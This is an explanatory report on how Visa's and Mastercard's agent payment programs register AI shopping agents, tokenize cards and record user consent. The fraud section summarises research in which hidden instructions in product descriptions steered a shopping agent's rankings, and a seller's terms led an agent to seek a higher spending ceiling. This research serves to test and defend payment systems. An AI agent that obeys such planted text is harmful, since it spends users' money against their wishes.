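# Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay: how card networks let AI agents buy things

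## What Visa and Mastercard launched in April 2025, and how far it has spread

Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay are programs that let an AI agent pay with a person's bank card. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to act for someone, in this case by finding and buying goods. Mastercard announced its program on 29 April 2025, and Visa announced its own a day later. Both companies replace the card number with a substitute number tied to a registered agent, and both let the cardholder limit what the agent may spend. The companies run the networks that carry payment messages between banks and write the rules that those banks and their merchants follow, but they don't issue cards or lend money.

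### An ordinary online purchase

Suppose a woman, the cardholder, buys an $80 pair of running shoes from a shop's website by typing in her card number, its expiry date and the security code. The shop, or merchant, sends these details to its acquirer, the bank or processor that takes card payments on its behalf. The acquirer sends a request for $80 to the card network, which routes it to the issuer, the bank that gave her the card. The issuer checks that the account is open, that she has enough money or credit, and that the payment does not look like fraud. Its approval or refusal travels back along the same route, usually within a couple of seconds. Later, the issuer pays the acquirer, the acquirer pays the shop, and the companies along the way keep fees out of the $80.

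If a shopper lets a shop save her card, the shop can store a network token instead of the card number. The token is a substitute number that the card network issues, and it works only for one party and for certain uses. The network keeps the list that matches tokens to real cards. A thief who copies the token from the shop's database cannot use it elsewhere, and the network can cancel it without the bank having to replace her card. Phone wallets already use the same technique for contactless payments.

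If the shoes never arrive, or she finds a payment on her statement that she did not make, she can dispute the payment with her issuer. The issuer can then reverse it under the network's rules, which is called a chargeback. The acquirer normally takes the money back from the merchant, who can contest the claim with evidence such as a delivery record. When a criminal has used a stolen card number online, the merchant's side usually bears the loss, because nobody checked that the buyer was the cardholder. If the issuer did authenticate her during checkout, for example with a code sent to her phone, network rules generally move the cost of fraud to the issuer. This liability shift gives merchants a reason to accept the extra step, even though it drives some customers away.

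An AI agent fits this arrangement badly. Online shops have spent years blocking automated visitors, since bots copy prices, buy up scarce stock and test stolen card numbers. *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) reported in October that Amazon and the bank JPMorgan were blocking AI agents. Many smaller sellers could not apply such a policy precisely, because only 23% of merchants can distinguish AI-driven traffic from human traffic, according to Visa's *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index* (2026). Visa sells tools for this problem, so it has an interest in the figure.

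Fraud checks are another obstacle. Merchants and issuers judge an online payment partly by signs of a familiar person at a keyboard, such as a known device, a plausible location and a normal typing speed. An agent may run on a server in a distant data center and fill in the whole form at once, as a criminal's script would. It also has no phone to receive the issuer's code. A user could get around some of these obstacles by giving the agent her card number, but then it could spend up to her credit limit at any shop that accepted its orders.

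### The two announcements

Mastercard (2025) proposed to deal with these problems by registering and verifying agents before they could pay, and by giving them "agentic tokens", which are network tokens issued for a registered agent's use. Issuers and merchants would be able to recognize an agent's payments, and cardholders would control what the agent could buy. The company planned to develop uses with Microsoft, work with IBM on business purchases, and extend its existing token services through the payment processors Braintree and Checkout.com. In its main example, a woman planning her 30th birthday party has an agent choose clothes to suit her style, the venue and the weather forecast, and then pay for them.

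Visa's *Find and Buy with AI* (2025), published the next day, lists more AI companies: Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Perplexity and Samsung, along with the payments company Stripe. Visa's equivalent of the agentic token was the "AI-ready card", a tokenized credential that also confirms that the consumer has chosen the agent to act for her. Consumers could set spending limits and conditions. They could also share some of their Visa purchase history to get better recommendations from the agent, which has obvious commercial value to the companies involved.

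Much less existed that week than a first reading of the announcements suggests. Tokens for saved cards and phone payments were already in wide use, as were the networks' tools for authenticating cardholders. Visa described a set of programming interfaces and a partner program in the present tense, so developers had something to build with. Both releases described consumer shopping through agents as still to come. Visa's product chief, Jack Forestell, said people would "soon" have agents that buy for them, and the company called AI commerce "a futuristic, relatively unknown concept". Mastercard wrote that it "will" work with nearly every partner it named, and its product chief, Jorn Lambert, spoke of "initial steps". Neither company named a shop where a cardholder could use an agent that day.

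### The rollout

On 10 September 2025, Mastercard (2025) said it would enable all US Mastercard cardholders for Agent Pay by the holiday season, with other countries to follow shortly afterwards. Customers of Citi and U.S. Bank would get the first chance to try it, as smaller technology companies such as PayOS, Firmly.AI and Basis Theory went live. This plan implies that ordinary cardholders could not yet make live payments through Agent Pay when it was announced. The target also measured readiness more than use, since a bank and a network can make a card eligible for agent payments while its owner has no agent, or has one that most shops reject.

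In 2026 both companies introduced products for merchants. On 8 April Visa (2026) launched Intelligent Commerce Connect, which lets a merchant or an agent developer link to Visa once and then handle agent payments in several competing formats. These include Visa's own Trusted Agent Protocol, which lets an agent prove to a website that Visa has registered it, and three from elsewhere: the Agentic Commerce Protocol, the Universal Commerce Protocol and the Machine Payments Protocol. Intelligent Commerce Connect can also take cards from other networks, subject to availability. On 9 September Mastercard (2026) launched a comparable product, Agent Connect, which it described as a simpler way for businesses to make their products visible to agents while keeping control over the sale.

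Between these two, on 10 June, Mastercard (2026) announced Agent Pay for Machines, which lets software pay other software, sometimes in fractions of a cent. In one of the company's examples, a florist tells an agent to set up a web shop within a fixed budget, and the agent buys the domain name, hosting and images from different suppliers. Payments can settle through cards, bank accounts or stablecoins, which are digital tokens pegged to a currency such as the dollar. More than 30 companies signed up as first participants or supporters, including Stripe, Adyen, Cloudflare and the crypto exchange Coinbase.

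On 17 September, Mastercard released a virtual card that individual shoppers can give to an agent. According to Sataua (2026) in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*, the cardholder can cap the agent's spending, restrict it to certain retailers, require approval before each checkout, or let it buy without asking. Mastercard launched the card with Alchemy, a supplier of blockchain infrastructure, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard and Alchemy Partner to Enable Everyday Agentic Payments* (2026). Visa had already worked with Alchemy on a virtual card for agents in June. Sataua also noted that Visa described Intelligent Commerce as still in deployment, almost 17 months after its launch.

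In November, Visa was still preparing companies to handle agent payments. On 18 November it opened the second phase of Agentic Ready, its program for this in Asia and the Pacific, with more than 50 acquirers, payment processors, gateways and merchants. FinWave Japan's *Visa、「Agentic Ready」第2段階を開始、AIエージェント決済の受け入れ整備を拡大* (2026) lists Rakuten Card, Mizuho Bank, Stripe and Adyen among them. The companies will assess their existing systems and try out agent payments in live conditions, testing how to identify a trustworthy agent and how to deal with it before, during and after a purchase. Visa expects more partners to join throughout 2027.

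Four days later Visa released a new version of Visa CLI, its experimental wallet for AI agents (PYMNTS, *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents*, 2026). *Visa Launches an Agent Wallet That Lets AI Agents Earn Stablecoins* (Faisal, 2026) explains that a US cardholder uses a Visa card to vouch for an agent, which then earns stablecoins for creative tasks on online marketplaces instead of buying things. The card serves as proof that a bank customer stands behind the agent, and need not be used to pay for anything.

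### How many payments agents make

Neither company appears to publish a count of agent payments. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports that Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its 2026 financial year but did not disclose how many came from agents. On its 27 October earnings call, Visa said that nearly 50 AI partners were live and that it expected to double that number within months. Chief executive Ryan McInerney told investors on the call that, for the coming year, agentic commerce "remains very small" next to the rest of the business. Visa expects automatic payment of invoices between companies to be among the first uses to gain commercial traction.

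The closest Mastercard has come to giving a figure is an estimate for the whole market. In July 2026, Hobart-Williams reported, it cited research attributing 0.4% of online purchases worldwide, and 0.2% of their value, to agents. These numbers imply that the average agent purchase is worth about half as much as the average online purchase. They cover purchases through any agent and any means of payment, so the share that passes through Agent Pay or Intelligent Commerce must be smaller. Forecasts vary too widely to help much, with some analysts expecting a market worth up to $5 trillion by 2030 and others only a tiny fraction of that.

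Lambert, Mastercard's product chief, had sounded more hopeful the week before McInerney spoke. In *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026), he said the industry had reached "a bit of a turning point". He said that a year earlier he and others had expected agentic commerce to grow out of technical protocols that take some skill to use, but that consumers had instead taken up ready-made personal agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots. But he still put "real adoption" in the near future. His account and McInerney's are broadly consistent if use is growing fast from almost nothing.

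Agents already make large numbers of payments through a rival system, x402, an open protocol that lets software pay for online services automatically, mostly in stablecoins. On Base, a blockchain that Coinbase incubated, the total number of x402 payments rose from roughly 1,500 in the middle of 2025 to more than 138 million by the third quarter of 2026, according to figures from the analytics company Chainalysis in Grigera Naón (2026), *AI agents are on a shopping spree*. That total is about one two-thousandth of the number of payments Visa handles in a year, and over 87% of the x402 payments were for less than 10 cents. Developers' agents make them to buy data, computing power and software tools. These payments are weak evidence that people want agents to shop for them, but they explain why Agent Pay for Machines exists, since the fee for an ordinary card payment can exceed the price of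 such a cheap service.

### Whether shoppers want it

The most widely reported 2026 survey on this point comes from ACI Worldwide, which sells payment software to banks and merchants and so gains if merchants invest in winning shoppers' trust. Sataua reports that 7% of US and UK consumers who buy fashion items would let an AI assistant make purchases without approval under predefined conditions. More than half were uncomfortable with AI buying for them at all. The features they valued most were price-drop alerts and comparisons across retailers, each chosen by 35%. Vartabedian (2026), in *Consumers trust AI to advise, but don’t consent to it purchasing*, puts the sample at more than 3,300 consumers, though the 7% may come from a smaller group of fashion shoppers.

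Clothes are a hard case for AI buying because many people enjoy choosing them, but Worldpay's *AI Agents Set to Transform How Americans Shop* has a nearly identical result for purchases in general. It found that 6% of Americans would trust an AI to buy without checking in first, and 44% would want to review every purchase. Worldpay is a payment processor with a stake in the market. YouGov, a polling company with no payment product to sell, found that about 65% of Americans trust AI to compare prices and only 14% trust it to place orders. A separate YouGov poll of 957 US clothes shoppers did not ask about letting AI buy, but nearly half of them did not want to use AI for clothes shopping in any form.

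By contrast, ConsumerAffairs (2026) reported that 69% of Americans would let AI buy something for them without approving the individual transaction, based on a survey by the marketing agency Croud. The wording probably accounts for much of the difference. Someone who would let AI reorder dishwasher tablets but not choose a coat could truthfully agree to let it buy "something", and routine purchases did attract the most trust in Croud's survey. Visa's own polling also shows how much the wording of a question can change the answer. Visa reported from a Harris Poll survey of May 2026 that 23% of US consumers trust generative AI to handle payments for them, and that 61% do when Visa secures the transaction. The second figure is weak evidence because Visa was asking about its own brand. The low figures seem the better guide to unsupervised buying, and Meta has designed Muse accordingly. It finds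 the goods and goes through checkout but leaves the final approval to the user.

### The contest over standards

Few shoppers are ready to delegate a purchase, so demand doesn't explain why new products are arriving so quickly. Phil Bruno, ACI's chief strategy and growth officer, gave Sataua another explanation: "This is a land grab for infrastructure standards." He argued that if the card networks set the rules for agents now, they can keep the resulting commerce in their own environments for decades. Bruno is hardly neutral, because ACI and Visa both sell payment services to merchants. But Karan Katyal of Adyen, a payments company that partners with Mastercard, made a similar point about timing in Mastercard's June announcement, saying that "the infrastructure decisions made now will determine how this space develops".

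Mastercard told Sataua that people's use of AI was "a matter of when, not if", which addressed demand but not the charge about standards. The networks' position on standards has to be inferred from their product announcements, in which both stress openness. Visa calls Intelligent Commerce Connect "network, protocol, and token vault-agnostic", meaning it works with other companies' cards, message formats and stores of tokens. Mastercard describes an "open ecosystem" and says it is drawing up common rules with its partners. Both networks also joined the foundation that oversees x402, alongside Google and Stripe, and Roberts reported that Mastercard had built its new agent payment tool on that protocol.

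This openness is real, but it is compatible with Bruno's argument. A merchant who uses Intelligent Commerce Connect to take a competitor's card still does so through the Visa Acceptance Platform. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026) reported in October that Mastercard wants agents to pay with tokenized versions of the cards shoppers have already chosen. That would preserve shoppers' preferences and rewards, and also keep purchases on a card network when the agent could have paid in stablecoins.

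## How an agent gets a card credential, instructions and an identity

Visa's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025) sets out the messages that an agent and Visa exchange during a purchase. In one example, a customer asks a shopping agent for men's black running shoes in size 10.5, with positive ratings, for no more than $150. Visa needs to know who runs the agent, whose card it will use and what that person asked for. If the agent buys from another company's website, the shop also needs a way to distinguish the agent from a criminal's script.

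### Registering the agent

The company behind the agent registers before any customer can pay through it. Visa gives the company a token requestor ID, which identifies it each time it asks for a token. The company also creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign the agent's messages. It registers the public key, which others can use to check the signatures but not to forge them. Visa runs its own list of approved agents, the Visa Agent Registry Service.

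A small developer can go through an "agent enabler", a company that holds the ID and connects to Visa for several agents at once. The enabler sends Visa the developer's legal name, website, city, country and contact address, and either a tax number or details of its acquirer. Whichever route a company takes, it tries its system on test data, passes certification and gets Visa's approval before it handles live payments.

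### Enrolling the card and creating a passkey

The man who wants the shoes opens an account on the company's website and enters his card details. Credit, debit and prepaid cards can all qualify if Visa can issue tokens for them. The agent sends an enrollment request, and Visa creates a token for the card but marks it as pending until the man proves his identity.

For this he uses a passkey, a cryptographic key on his phone or computer that he unlocks with his fingerprint, face or PIN. The issuer first decides whether to accept the link between the device and the card. If it accepts, he can create the passkey immediately. If it has doubts, it can send him a one-time code by text or email, or ask him to confirm in his banking app or by phone. He can then use the passkey for any purchase with the same device and card, without Visa having to consult the issuer about his identity each time.

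An agent has no phone to receive the issuer's code, so any code goes to the cardholder during setup, when they are present, rather than at checkout. In its December 2025 revision of the guide, Visa still called the passkey service a pilot that "might contain bugs or unfinished work". It now lists passkeys among the requirements for companies that connect directly to Intelligent Commerce.

### Writing the purchase instruction

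The man types his request and verifies his identity again. The agent then sends Visa a purchase instruction, the stored record of what he lets it buy, and Visa returns a reference number for it. For the shoes, the main fields could look like this:

| Field | Entry for the shoes | Can software check it exactly? |
|---|---|---|
| Spending threshold (required) | 150.00 US dollars | Yes, against the total price |
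| Expiry time (required) | A date and time, such as noon next Friday | Yes, against a clock |
| Description (required) | Men's black running shoes, size 10.5, rated positively | No, because it is free text that a person or an AI model has to interpret |
| Quantity (optional) | 1 | Yes, if the order states a quantity |
| Preferred merchant (optional) | Blank, or the name of a shop | Partly: software can compare names, but a preference is not a prohibition |

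The agent can also include the customer's original words and a schedule for repeat purchases, such as once a week.

Visa tells developers that the instruction lets its platform verify that the agent is following the customer's intent, but does not explain how the platform would compare a pair of shoes with the description. The agent's later request for the card credential suggests what Visa could check. The agent must state the total price, the currency, and the merchant's name, country and web address. It may also give the product's name, quantity and features, as in Visa's sample request for ten balloons with the color "red". Visa can therefore always compare a total of $170 with a threshold of $150, but it can compare the shoe size only if the agent has supplied it.

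If the customer decides he wants a pair that costs $165, the agent sends an updated instruction with a higher threshold and new evidence that he has verified his identity. The agent needs similar evidence to cancel the instruction.

### Choosing, paying and confirming

The agent searches for shoes and shows the man a list. He picks a pair, the agent shows him the cards he has enrolled, and he picks a card. The agent can retrieve the credential only after he has made both choices. It sends Visa the instruction's reference number and the details of the sale, and Visa checks the agent's signature against its registry. Visa then supplies the token, which in a typical online payment is sent with a cryptogram, a one-time code showing that the request is authentic. The agent submits the payment, which follows the usual route to the issuer. The agent then reports the result to Visa, receives the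 status "completed" and tells the man that he has bought the shoes.

The agent in Visa's documentation is less independent than the word "agent" suggests. It finds the shoes and handles the payment, while the customer chooses the product and the card. In another of Visa's sample requests, the customer asks the agent to "find and purchase" a list of school supplies for under $100, but the published workflow includes no way to skip the customer's choice.

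The man verifies his identity when he submits the instruction, before he has seen any shoes. The workflow doesn't require a second passkey check after he picks a pair, so his verified approval covers only the general request. The agent's final report to Visa must include the merchant and the total but doesn't have to identify the product, so the report could be the same for a pair in size 9 as for one in size 10.5.

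### How a shop recognizes the agent

Visa wrote this workflow for a business that runs an agent on its own website and takes payment through its own system. An agent that visits other companies' shops also has to get past their bot defenses. For this, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard Agent Pay both rely on Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard for signing automated web requests. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, set up a working group on it in October 2025, according to Mastercard's merchant guide *Level 1 Agentic Commerce*.

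When the agent opens a page of running shoes, it attaches a signature to its request. The signature covers the shop's domain and the page's address. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025) explains that this stops anyone from reusing the signature on another site. The agent also sends what the shop needs to check the signature: the name of the key, the signature's creation and expiry times, a one-time value called a nonce, and a tag for the type of visit. According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, the shop's main task is to rebuild the text that the agent signed and test the signature with the agent's public key.

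Many shops can leave this work to a network provider such as Cloudflare, Akamai or Fastly, which handles traffic between a website and its visitors. Cloudflare worked on the method with both card companies. Lohe and Allen, in *Securing agentic commerce*, explain that Cloudflare looks up the agent's public key in a directory hosted by Visa or Mastercard and confirms that the signature has not expired. It checks its recent records for the nonce, because a repeated value suggests someone has copied an earlier request. It then checks the tag and verifies the signature.

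Visa has two tags, "agent-browser-auth" for browsing and "agent-payer-auth" for paying. The checklist in Cloudflare's post requires one of these, but the post's sample header uses "web-bot-auth", a general tag that Mastercard associates with agents outside the card programs, such as ChatGPT's. A request copied from the sample would fail Cloudflare's check, so developers should take the tag from Visa's specification.

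Mastercard's guide contains similar mistakes. Merchants following it must reject signatures that are valid for more than eight minutes, but its sample signature is valid for an hour. Its sample code accepts Visa's two tags but rejects "Agent-pay-auth", the tag Mastercard assigns to its own agents, so a merchant that copied the code would turn away agents Mastercard had approved. These mistakes don't weaken the method itself.

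A shop that wants more assurance can also check the payment details. Mastercard's *Level 2 Agentic Commerce* describes how the agent can attach a signed hash, a short code computed from the card number, expiry date and security code it intends to submit. The shop computes the same code from the details entered in its checkout form. If the two codes differ, a malicious script may have altered the form, or the agent may have filled it in wrongly, and Mastercard tells the shop to decline the payment. The agent uses the same key and nonce for the hash as for its web request, so a thief cannot move the payment details to a different request.

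The agent can identify its user to the shop in another signed message, so a regular customer can get loyalty points or member prices when the agent buys for them. With the customer's consent, an agent using Visa's protocol can also share their email address, phone number or loyalty number.

Agents that people run themselves with open-source software, such as OpenClaw, have no signature from either network's program. Mastercard advises shops not to block these agents just because they lack a signature, and to apply the checks they would use for any online card payment.

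### Mastercard's tokens and the ordinary checkout form

In October 2025, Mastercard set out its rules for shops, called the Agent Pay Acceptance Framework (Fourez, 2025, *Scaling agentic commerce with trust*). Mastercard registers and verifies each agent, then lets it pay with agentic tokens. According to the guide for merchants, certification covers how an agent authenticates customers, protects card details and personal data, and records what the customer asked for.

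To buy the shoes with a Mastercard, the man identifies himself to the company that runs the agent and authorizes the purchase. The company requests a token from the network, which can limit the token's use to one payment, one merchant or a set period. The agent fills in the shop's normal checkout form with what Fourez calls a Dynamic Token Verification Code, "an agentic token formatted for standard card payment fields". The form accepts the token as if it were a card number. The shop's payment processor sends it to the network, which replaces it with the real card details before the request reaches the issuer. The shop can therefore accept the payment without rewriting its checkout.

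An agent may log in to a customer's account with a shop but may not use the card saved there. Mastercard explains that without an agentic token, the issuer could not recognize the payment as an agent's and apply the right risk controls.

The shop may also have to adjust 3-D Secure, which issuers use to verify a cardholder's identity during an online purchase. An agent usually cannot answer the issuer's challenge. Mastercard tells shops either to skip the check for verified agents or to expect a response that marks the cardholder as unauthenticated, and not to treat that response as a sign of fraud. The agent's operator verifies the cardholder before the purchase instead. A newer version of 3-D Secure may help by letting the issuer contact the cardholder separately through his banking app.

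Merchants with a closer technical connection to agents can receive more detail about the purchase. Fourez lists the contents of the basket, the spending limit, the period in which the agent may buy, and whether the agent is assisting the customer or acting independently. Visa's purchase instruction contains much of the same information, but here the merchant receives it and can keep it as evidence for a dispute.

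### The layers of Verifiable Intent

In March 2026 Mastercard and Google introduced Verifiable Intent, a more elaborate way to record what a customer authorized. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) presents it as a shared record for consumers, merchants and issuers. In the technical description, *Verifiable Intent* (Mastercard, 2026), the record consists of two or three signed layers. Each layer that delegates authority specifies the key that must sign the next, so a merchant or network can trace an agent's purchase back to the cardholder. The layers use a format called SD-JWT, which lets the holder hide some fields without invalidating the signature.

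The first layer connects the man to his card. A credential provider, which could be the card's issuer, signs a file containing his email address, the card's last four digits, the card network's name and his device's public key. The file is valid for about a year, so he doesn't need a new one for each purchase.

He creates the second layer when he asks for the shoes, and signs it with the key on his device. According to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group that develops passkey standards, he completes a biometric check before the agent can buy. What he signs depends on how much he wants to delegate:

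- In **immediate mode** he reviews a particular pair at a particular price and signs the final checkout and payment details. The agent only forwards them, and the approval lasts about 15 minutes.
- In **autonomous mode** he signs limits, such as a maximum of $150 and a list of approved shops, and names the agent's key. The agent can then choose and buy the shoes without him for a period of between 24 hours and 30 days.

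Only autonomous mode needs a third layer, because the agent makes its own decision only in that mode. The agent signs two files, each valid for about five minutes. One file gives the network the final payment details, and the other gives the merchant the contents of the checkout. Both contain the same hash of the checkout, which shows that they concern the same purchase. The network can match the payment to an order without learning from its file what the order contains, and the merchant's file does not include the payment details.

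When the agent makes the purchase, software checks the amount, the payee and the merchant against the man's limits. The product's name, brand, color and size are included only as information. The signature would prove that he had asked for black shoes in size 10.5, but the basic checks would not stop the agent from buying brown ones in size 9. Customers can also limit a purchase to certain items. A list of exact product codes might solve the problem, but somebody would have to choose the acceptable shoes in advance, which is much of the work the man wanted to delegate.

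Verifiable Intent is still an early draft. Mastercard lists it as version 0.1 and names Google, Fiserv, IBM, Checkout.com, Basis Theory, Worldpay and Adyen as partners. Fourez promised in March to build it into Agent Pay within months. Mastercard's testing guide, *Preparing for Agentic Commerce*, includes it only at the most advanced of three integration levels, for merchants that take part in Agent Pay. A shop that only accepts tokens through its checkout form does not have to check any of the layers. The specification leaves dispute resolution and key management to others.

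### Where the two designs differ

The two programs use different terms but have several features in common. Both register agents, replace card numbers with tokens and use Web Bot Auth, and both can use passkeys to verify the cardholder. Mastercard's guide also describes Mastercard, Visa and American Express agents entering tokens in the standard card fields of ordinary checkout forms.

The two networks' tags differ slightly. A Visa agent changes its tag when it moves from browsing to paying, so a shop can use the tag to let it into the catalog but refuse it at the checkout. Lohe and Allen write that both networks' tags distinguish browsing from paying, but Mastercard lists the same tag for every stage of a purchase. A shop would have to use the page a Mastercard agent requested to tell whether the agent was about to pay.

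A more important difference is where the customer's instruction is kept. Visa stores it and gives the agent a reference number, which the agent needs to retrieve the credential. Visa can therefore stop a purchase that exceeds the customer's limit before the merchant receives a payment request. The signed messages that a Visa agent sends to a merchant identify the agent, the customer and the payment details, but their listed fields don't include the instruction. Under Verifiable Intent, the agent carries signed evidence of the instruction that the merchant and the network can each check. The merchant then has some proof of its own, but must handle a more complicated set of keys and files.

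Verifiable Intent also specifies how an agent can buy while its user is away, whereas Visa's published workflow requires the user to pick the shoes and the card. Mastercard's design is more ambitious in this respect but less settled. The part that would prove what an absent customer had authorized is still a draft, while Visa's guide gives developers live addresses where their agents can send each request.

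## Fraud, deceived agents and the limits of recorded consent

A purchase through an agent can go wrong even when every signature is valid and the price is within the limit. Suppose the man who wanted black running shoes in size 10.5 finds an unwelcome $140 charge on his statement. A thief may have enrolled his card, or a criminal's bot may have posed as a registered agent. Or his own agent may have made the purchase because a dishonest seller deceived it or it misunderstood him. The networks' safeguards work much better against the thief and the bot than against a genuine agent that buys the wrong thing.

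| Failure | Main safeguard | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A thief enrolls or uses someone else's card | The issuer's identity check, then a passkey | Stops a thief who has only the card details |
| A bot poses as a registered agent | A signature that the shop checks against the network's registry | Stops the bot, unless it has a registered agent's private key |
| Something a genuine agent reads deceives it | Limits on price, seller and time | Limits the loss |
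| A genuine agent misreads its user | The same limits | Limits the loss |

If the user also approves the final purchase, he can stop a deceived or mistaken agent, provided he notices the error.

### Stolen cards and false agents

To use a copied card number through Visa's program, a thief has to enroll it first, which requires proof of identity. A thief who breaks into the man's shopping-agent account instead still needs his passkey to submit a new purchase instruction. Enrollment is the weak point, because a thief who tricks the cardholder into giving up the issuer's one-time code could create a passkey on their own device and pass later checks as the cardholder. The spending limit wouldn't help, because the thief would set it. Verifiable Intent doesn't close this gap, since Mastercard leaves cardholder enrollment outside the specification.

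*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated another way to use stolen cards, in Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), where users sign "mandates" stating what an agent may buy. A fraudster ran their own shopping agent and had it report that the cardholder had already passed an identity check. The payment side accepted the report without verifying its source and skipped the real check. This flaw doesn't directly apply to Visa, which asks the agent for evidence of the passkey check. Mastercard's advice to shops relies on the agent's operator to verify the cardholder, so safety depends heavily on how well Mastercard vets operators.

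A bot needs a registered agent's private key to impersonate that agent. If it steals the key, its signatures will look genuine, because a signature proves only that someone used the key. But the bot may not need to impersonate an agent. It can arrive without a signature, as legitimate open-source agents do, and a shop that follows Mastercard's advice will run the usual checks for an online card payment.

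*Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reports that both networks had released products to manage the risks of agents by mid-September 2026. They had also begun working with Ant International, a Singapore-based payments company, on identifying agents. According to Business Wire's *Ant International, Mastercard and Visa Initiate Collaboration on Know-Your-Agent Interoperability* (2026), the planned framework would make it simpler to register and identify an agent across networks, while each network would keep its own verification process.

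The Next Web's *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on ID checks* reports that the three companies have separate protocols and will explore common principles. The project is therefore at an earlier stage than Adams suggested by calling it a shared protocol. It covers payments in Singapore, and the companies will work through a platform convened by the country's central bank. Common identification would make false agents easier to spot, but a seller could still deceive an agent that all three companies recognized.

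### Agents deceived by what they read

An agent choosing a pair of shoes has to read product pages and reviews that strangers wrote. Prompt injection is text placed there to make the agent act against its user's wishes. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an industry body of AI developers, lists it among the main ways to attack agents and warns that agents dealing with the public are more exposed to untrusted text. Registration does not protect against this attack, because the agent and its user are both genuine.

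Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, tested prompt injection on a shopping system they built to follow the first version of AP2. Four agents represented the shopper, the merchant, the payment processor and the store of payment credentials. All ran on Gemini-2.5-Flash, a fast, low-cost Google model from 2025. The shopper always asked for basketball shoes for outdoor use. In ten trials with ordinary product descriptions, the agent never put an irrelevant product first. In ten more, one product's description contained hidden instructions, and the agent ranked that product first every time. In six of those ten, the ranking clearly contradicted the shopper's preferences, such as a choice of brand.

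This was a small experiment with one request and one model, and newer models may resist such text better. Debi and colleagues measured rankings, not completed purchases. Under this version of AP2, the shopper approves the cart before paying, so he could still refuse the planted shoes, but he would be comparing them with alternatives ranked by the same deceived agent. Approval in Visa's workflow has the same weakness, because the customer also picks from a list the agent has drawn up. The researchers did not test an agent from either card program, so their success rate can't be applied to those programs.

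Aviv and colleagues studied AP2's second version, released in April 2026, which also lets an agent buy while its user is away. They cataloged 48 threats and rated eight of them high, assuming no defenses were in place. No complete AP2 deployment was public, so they built a test system and demonstrated five attacks that covered all eight high-rated threats. They name GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 as the models behind their evaluation tools but do not name one for the shopping agents in their demonstrations. The attacks show what the design permits but give little evidence of how often a particular model would fall for them.

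In one attack, a user asked for a camera for no more than $50. The seller's terms and price quote led the agent to ask for permission to spend up to $80, with no restriction on whom it could pay. The user saw the extra $30 described as headroom for the checkout and approved it. The seller then charged $80 for the same camera, and every signature was valid. The attack relied on an earlier change to the agent's instructions that had weakened its check for such discrepancies, so an ordinary seller could not do this to any agent it chose.

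The researchers' remedy includes ordinary software, outside the AI model, that rejects any proposed ceiling above the user's limit. Visa similarly compares the price with a spending threshold, but the agent sends Visa that threshold. If the user's limit is $150 and the agent sends $200, Visa's check won't block a $170 purchase.

Fourez describes Verifiable Intent as aligned with AP2. In both, the user signs limits, the agent signs the final purchase, and a common code ties the payment to the order. The central finding of *Beyond the Mandate*, that signatures protect what someone signed but not the reading and reasoning that produced it, therefore applies to both. The paper's specific attacks may not work against Verifiable Intent, which the researchers did not test.

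Automated testing helps least with this kind of deception. Aviv and colleagues wrote a scanner that looks for flaws in AP2 systems and tested it on 18 weaknesses they had planted. The scanner found only five of the nine that could lead to a mandate that differed from the user's intent, but it found all nine of the others, which included replayed approvals and confusion over who had made a request.

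### Faults in the protocols

In *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for faults in the protocols' rules and tested no AI model. They translated AP2, x402, the Agentic Commerce Protocol and the Machine Payments Protocol into formal logic and checked them with Tamarin, a program that either proves that a security property holds in every possible run of a protocol or finds a run that breaks it. Their analysis let the agent do anything the protocol allowed, for any reason.

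The study covered 86 cases. It reproduced 46 that were already known or served as calibration, and found 40 new faults: 13 in x402, 12 in the Machine Payments Protocol, 10 in AP2 and 5 in the Agentic Commerce Protocol. Several could harm a customer without any fraud. With one payment method in the Machine Payments Protocol, a payment can succeed while the delivery fails, and a simple retry then pays again. One interface to the Agentic Commerce Protocol doesn't require the reference number that would identify a repeated order as a duplicate. In AP2's software, a merchant with no ID on record can be confused with another that has the same name and web address.

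These protocols matter to card users because Visa's Intelligent Commerce Connect handles two of them, and Mastercard built its virtual card for agents on x402. Jiang and colleagues did not test either product, or the Trusted Agent Protocol or Verifiable Intent. A company can also add checks that a protocol lacks. All 13 new x402 faults appeared in Coinbase's software, though other implementations blocked two.

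None of this research measures fraud or mistaken purchases by real cardholders. Aviv and colleagues say they did not measure effects on card networks, and *SoK*, a survey of security in agent commerce by Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), excludes traditional payment systems. The studies therefore give no loss rate for Agent Pay or Intelligent Commerce. Even with a full list of known incidents, calculating one would require a count of agent payments.

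### What a signed approval proves

An agent can buy the wrong shoes without anyone deceiving it. It may mistake a British size for an American one, or take "running shoes" to include trail shoes. It may also guess at details the request leaves out, a problem listed in Aviv and colleagues' catalog. If the user didn't set a maximum price, for instance, the agent could choose one instead of asking.

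A valid signature is good evidence that someone who could unlock the man's device approved certain words and a certain limit, and that nobody has altered them since, but it cannot prove that he foresaw this purchase or that the agent chose well. Mastercard's specification uses fairly careful wording, and describes evidence that the agent's actions "were within the scope delegated by a human user". Since the basic checks don't cover the product's size, a $140 pair in size 9 from an approved shop could be within scope.

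The specification lists an agent selecting the wrong product as a risk. The signed description doesn't remove that risk, but it could help the man show afterward that the agent made a mistake. Mastercard also leaves compliance with payment law outside the scope of the specification.

Fourez was bolder when he introduced Verifiable Intent. He asked how people can know that an agent is doing "exactly what we asked — and nothing more", and promised a clear audit trail for disputes. Verifiable Intent is much better at showing that an agent did not exceed its user's instructions than at showing that it followed them exactly.

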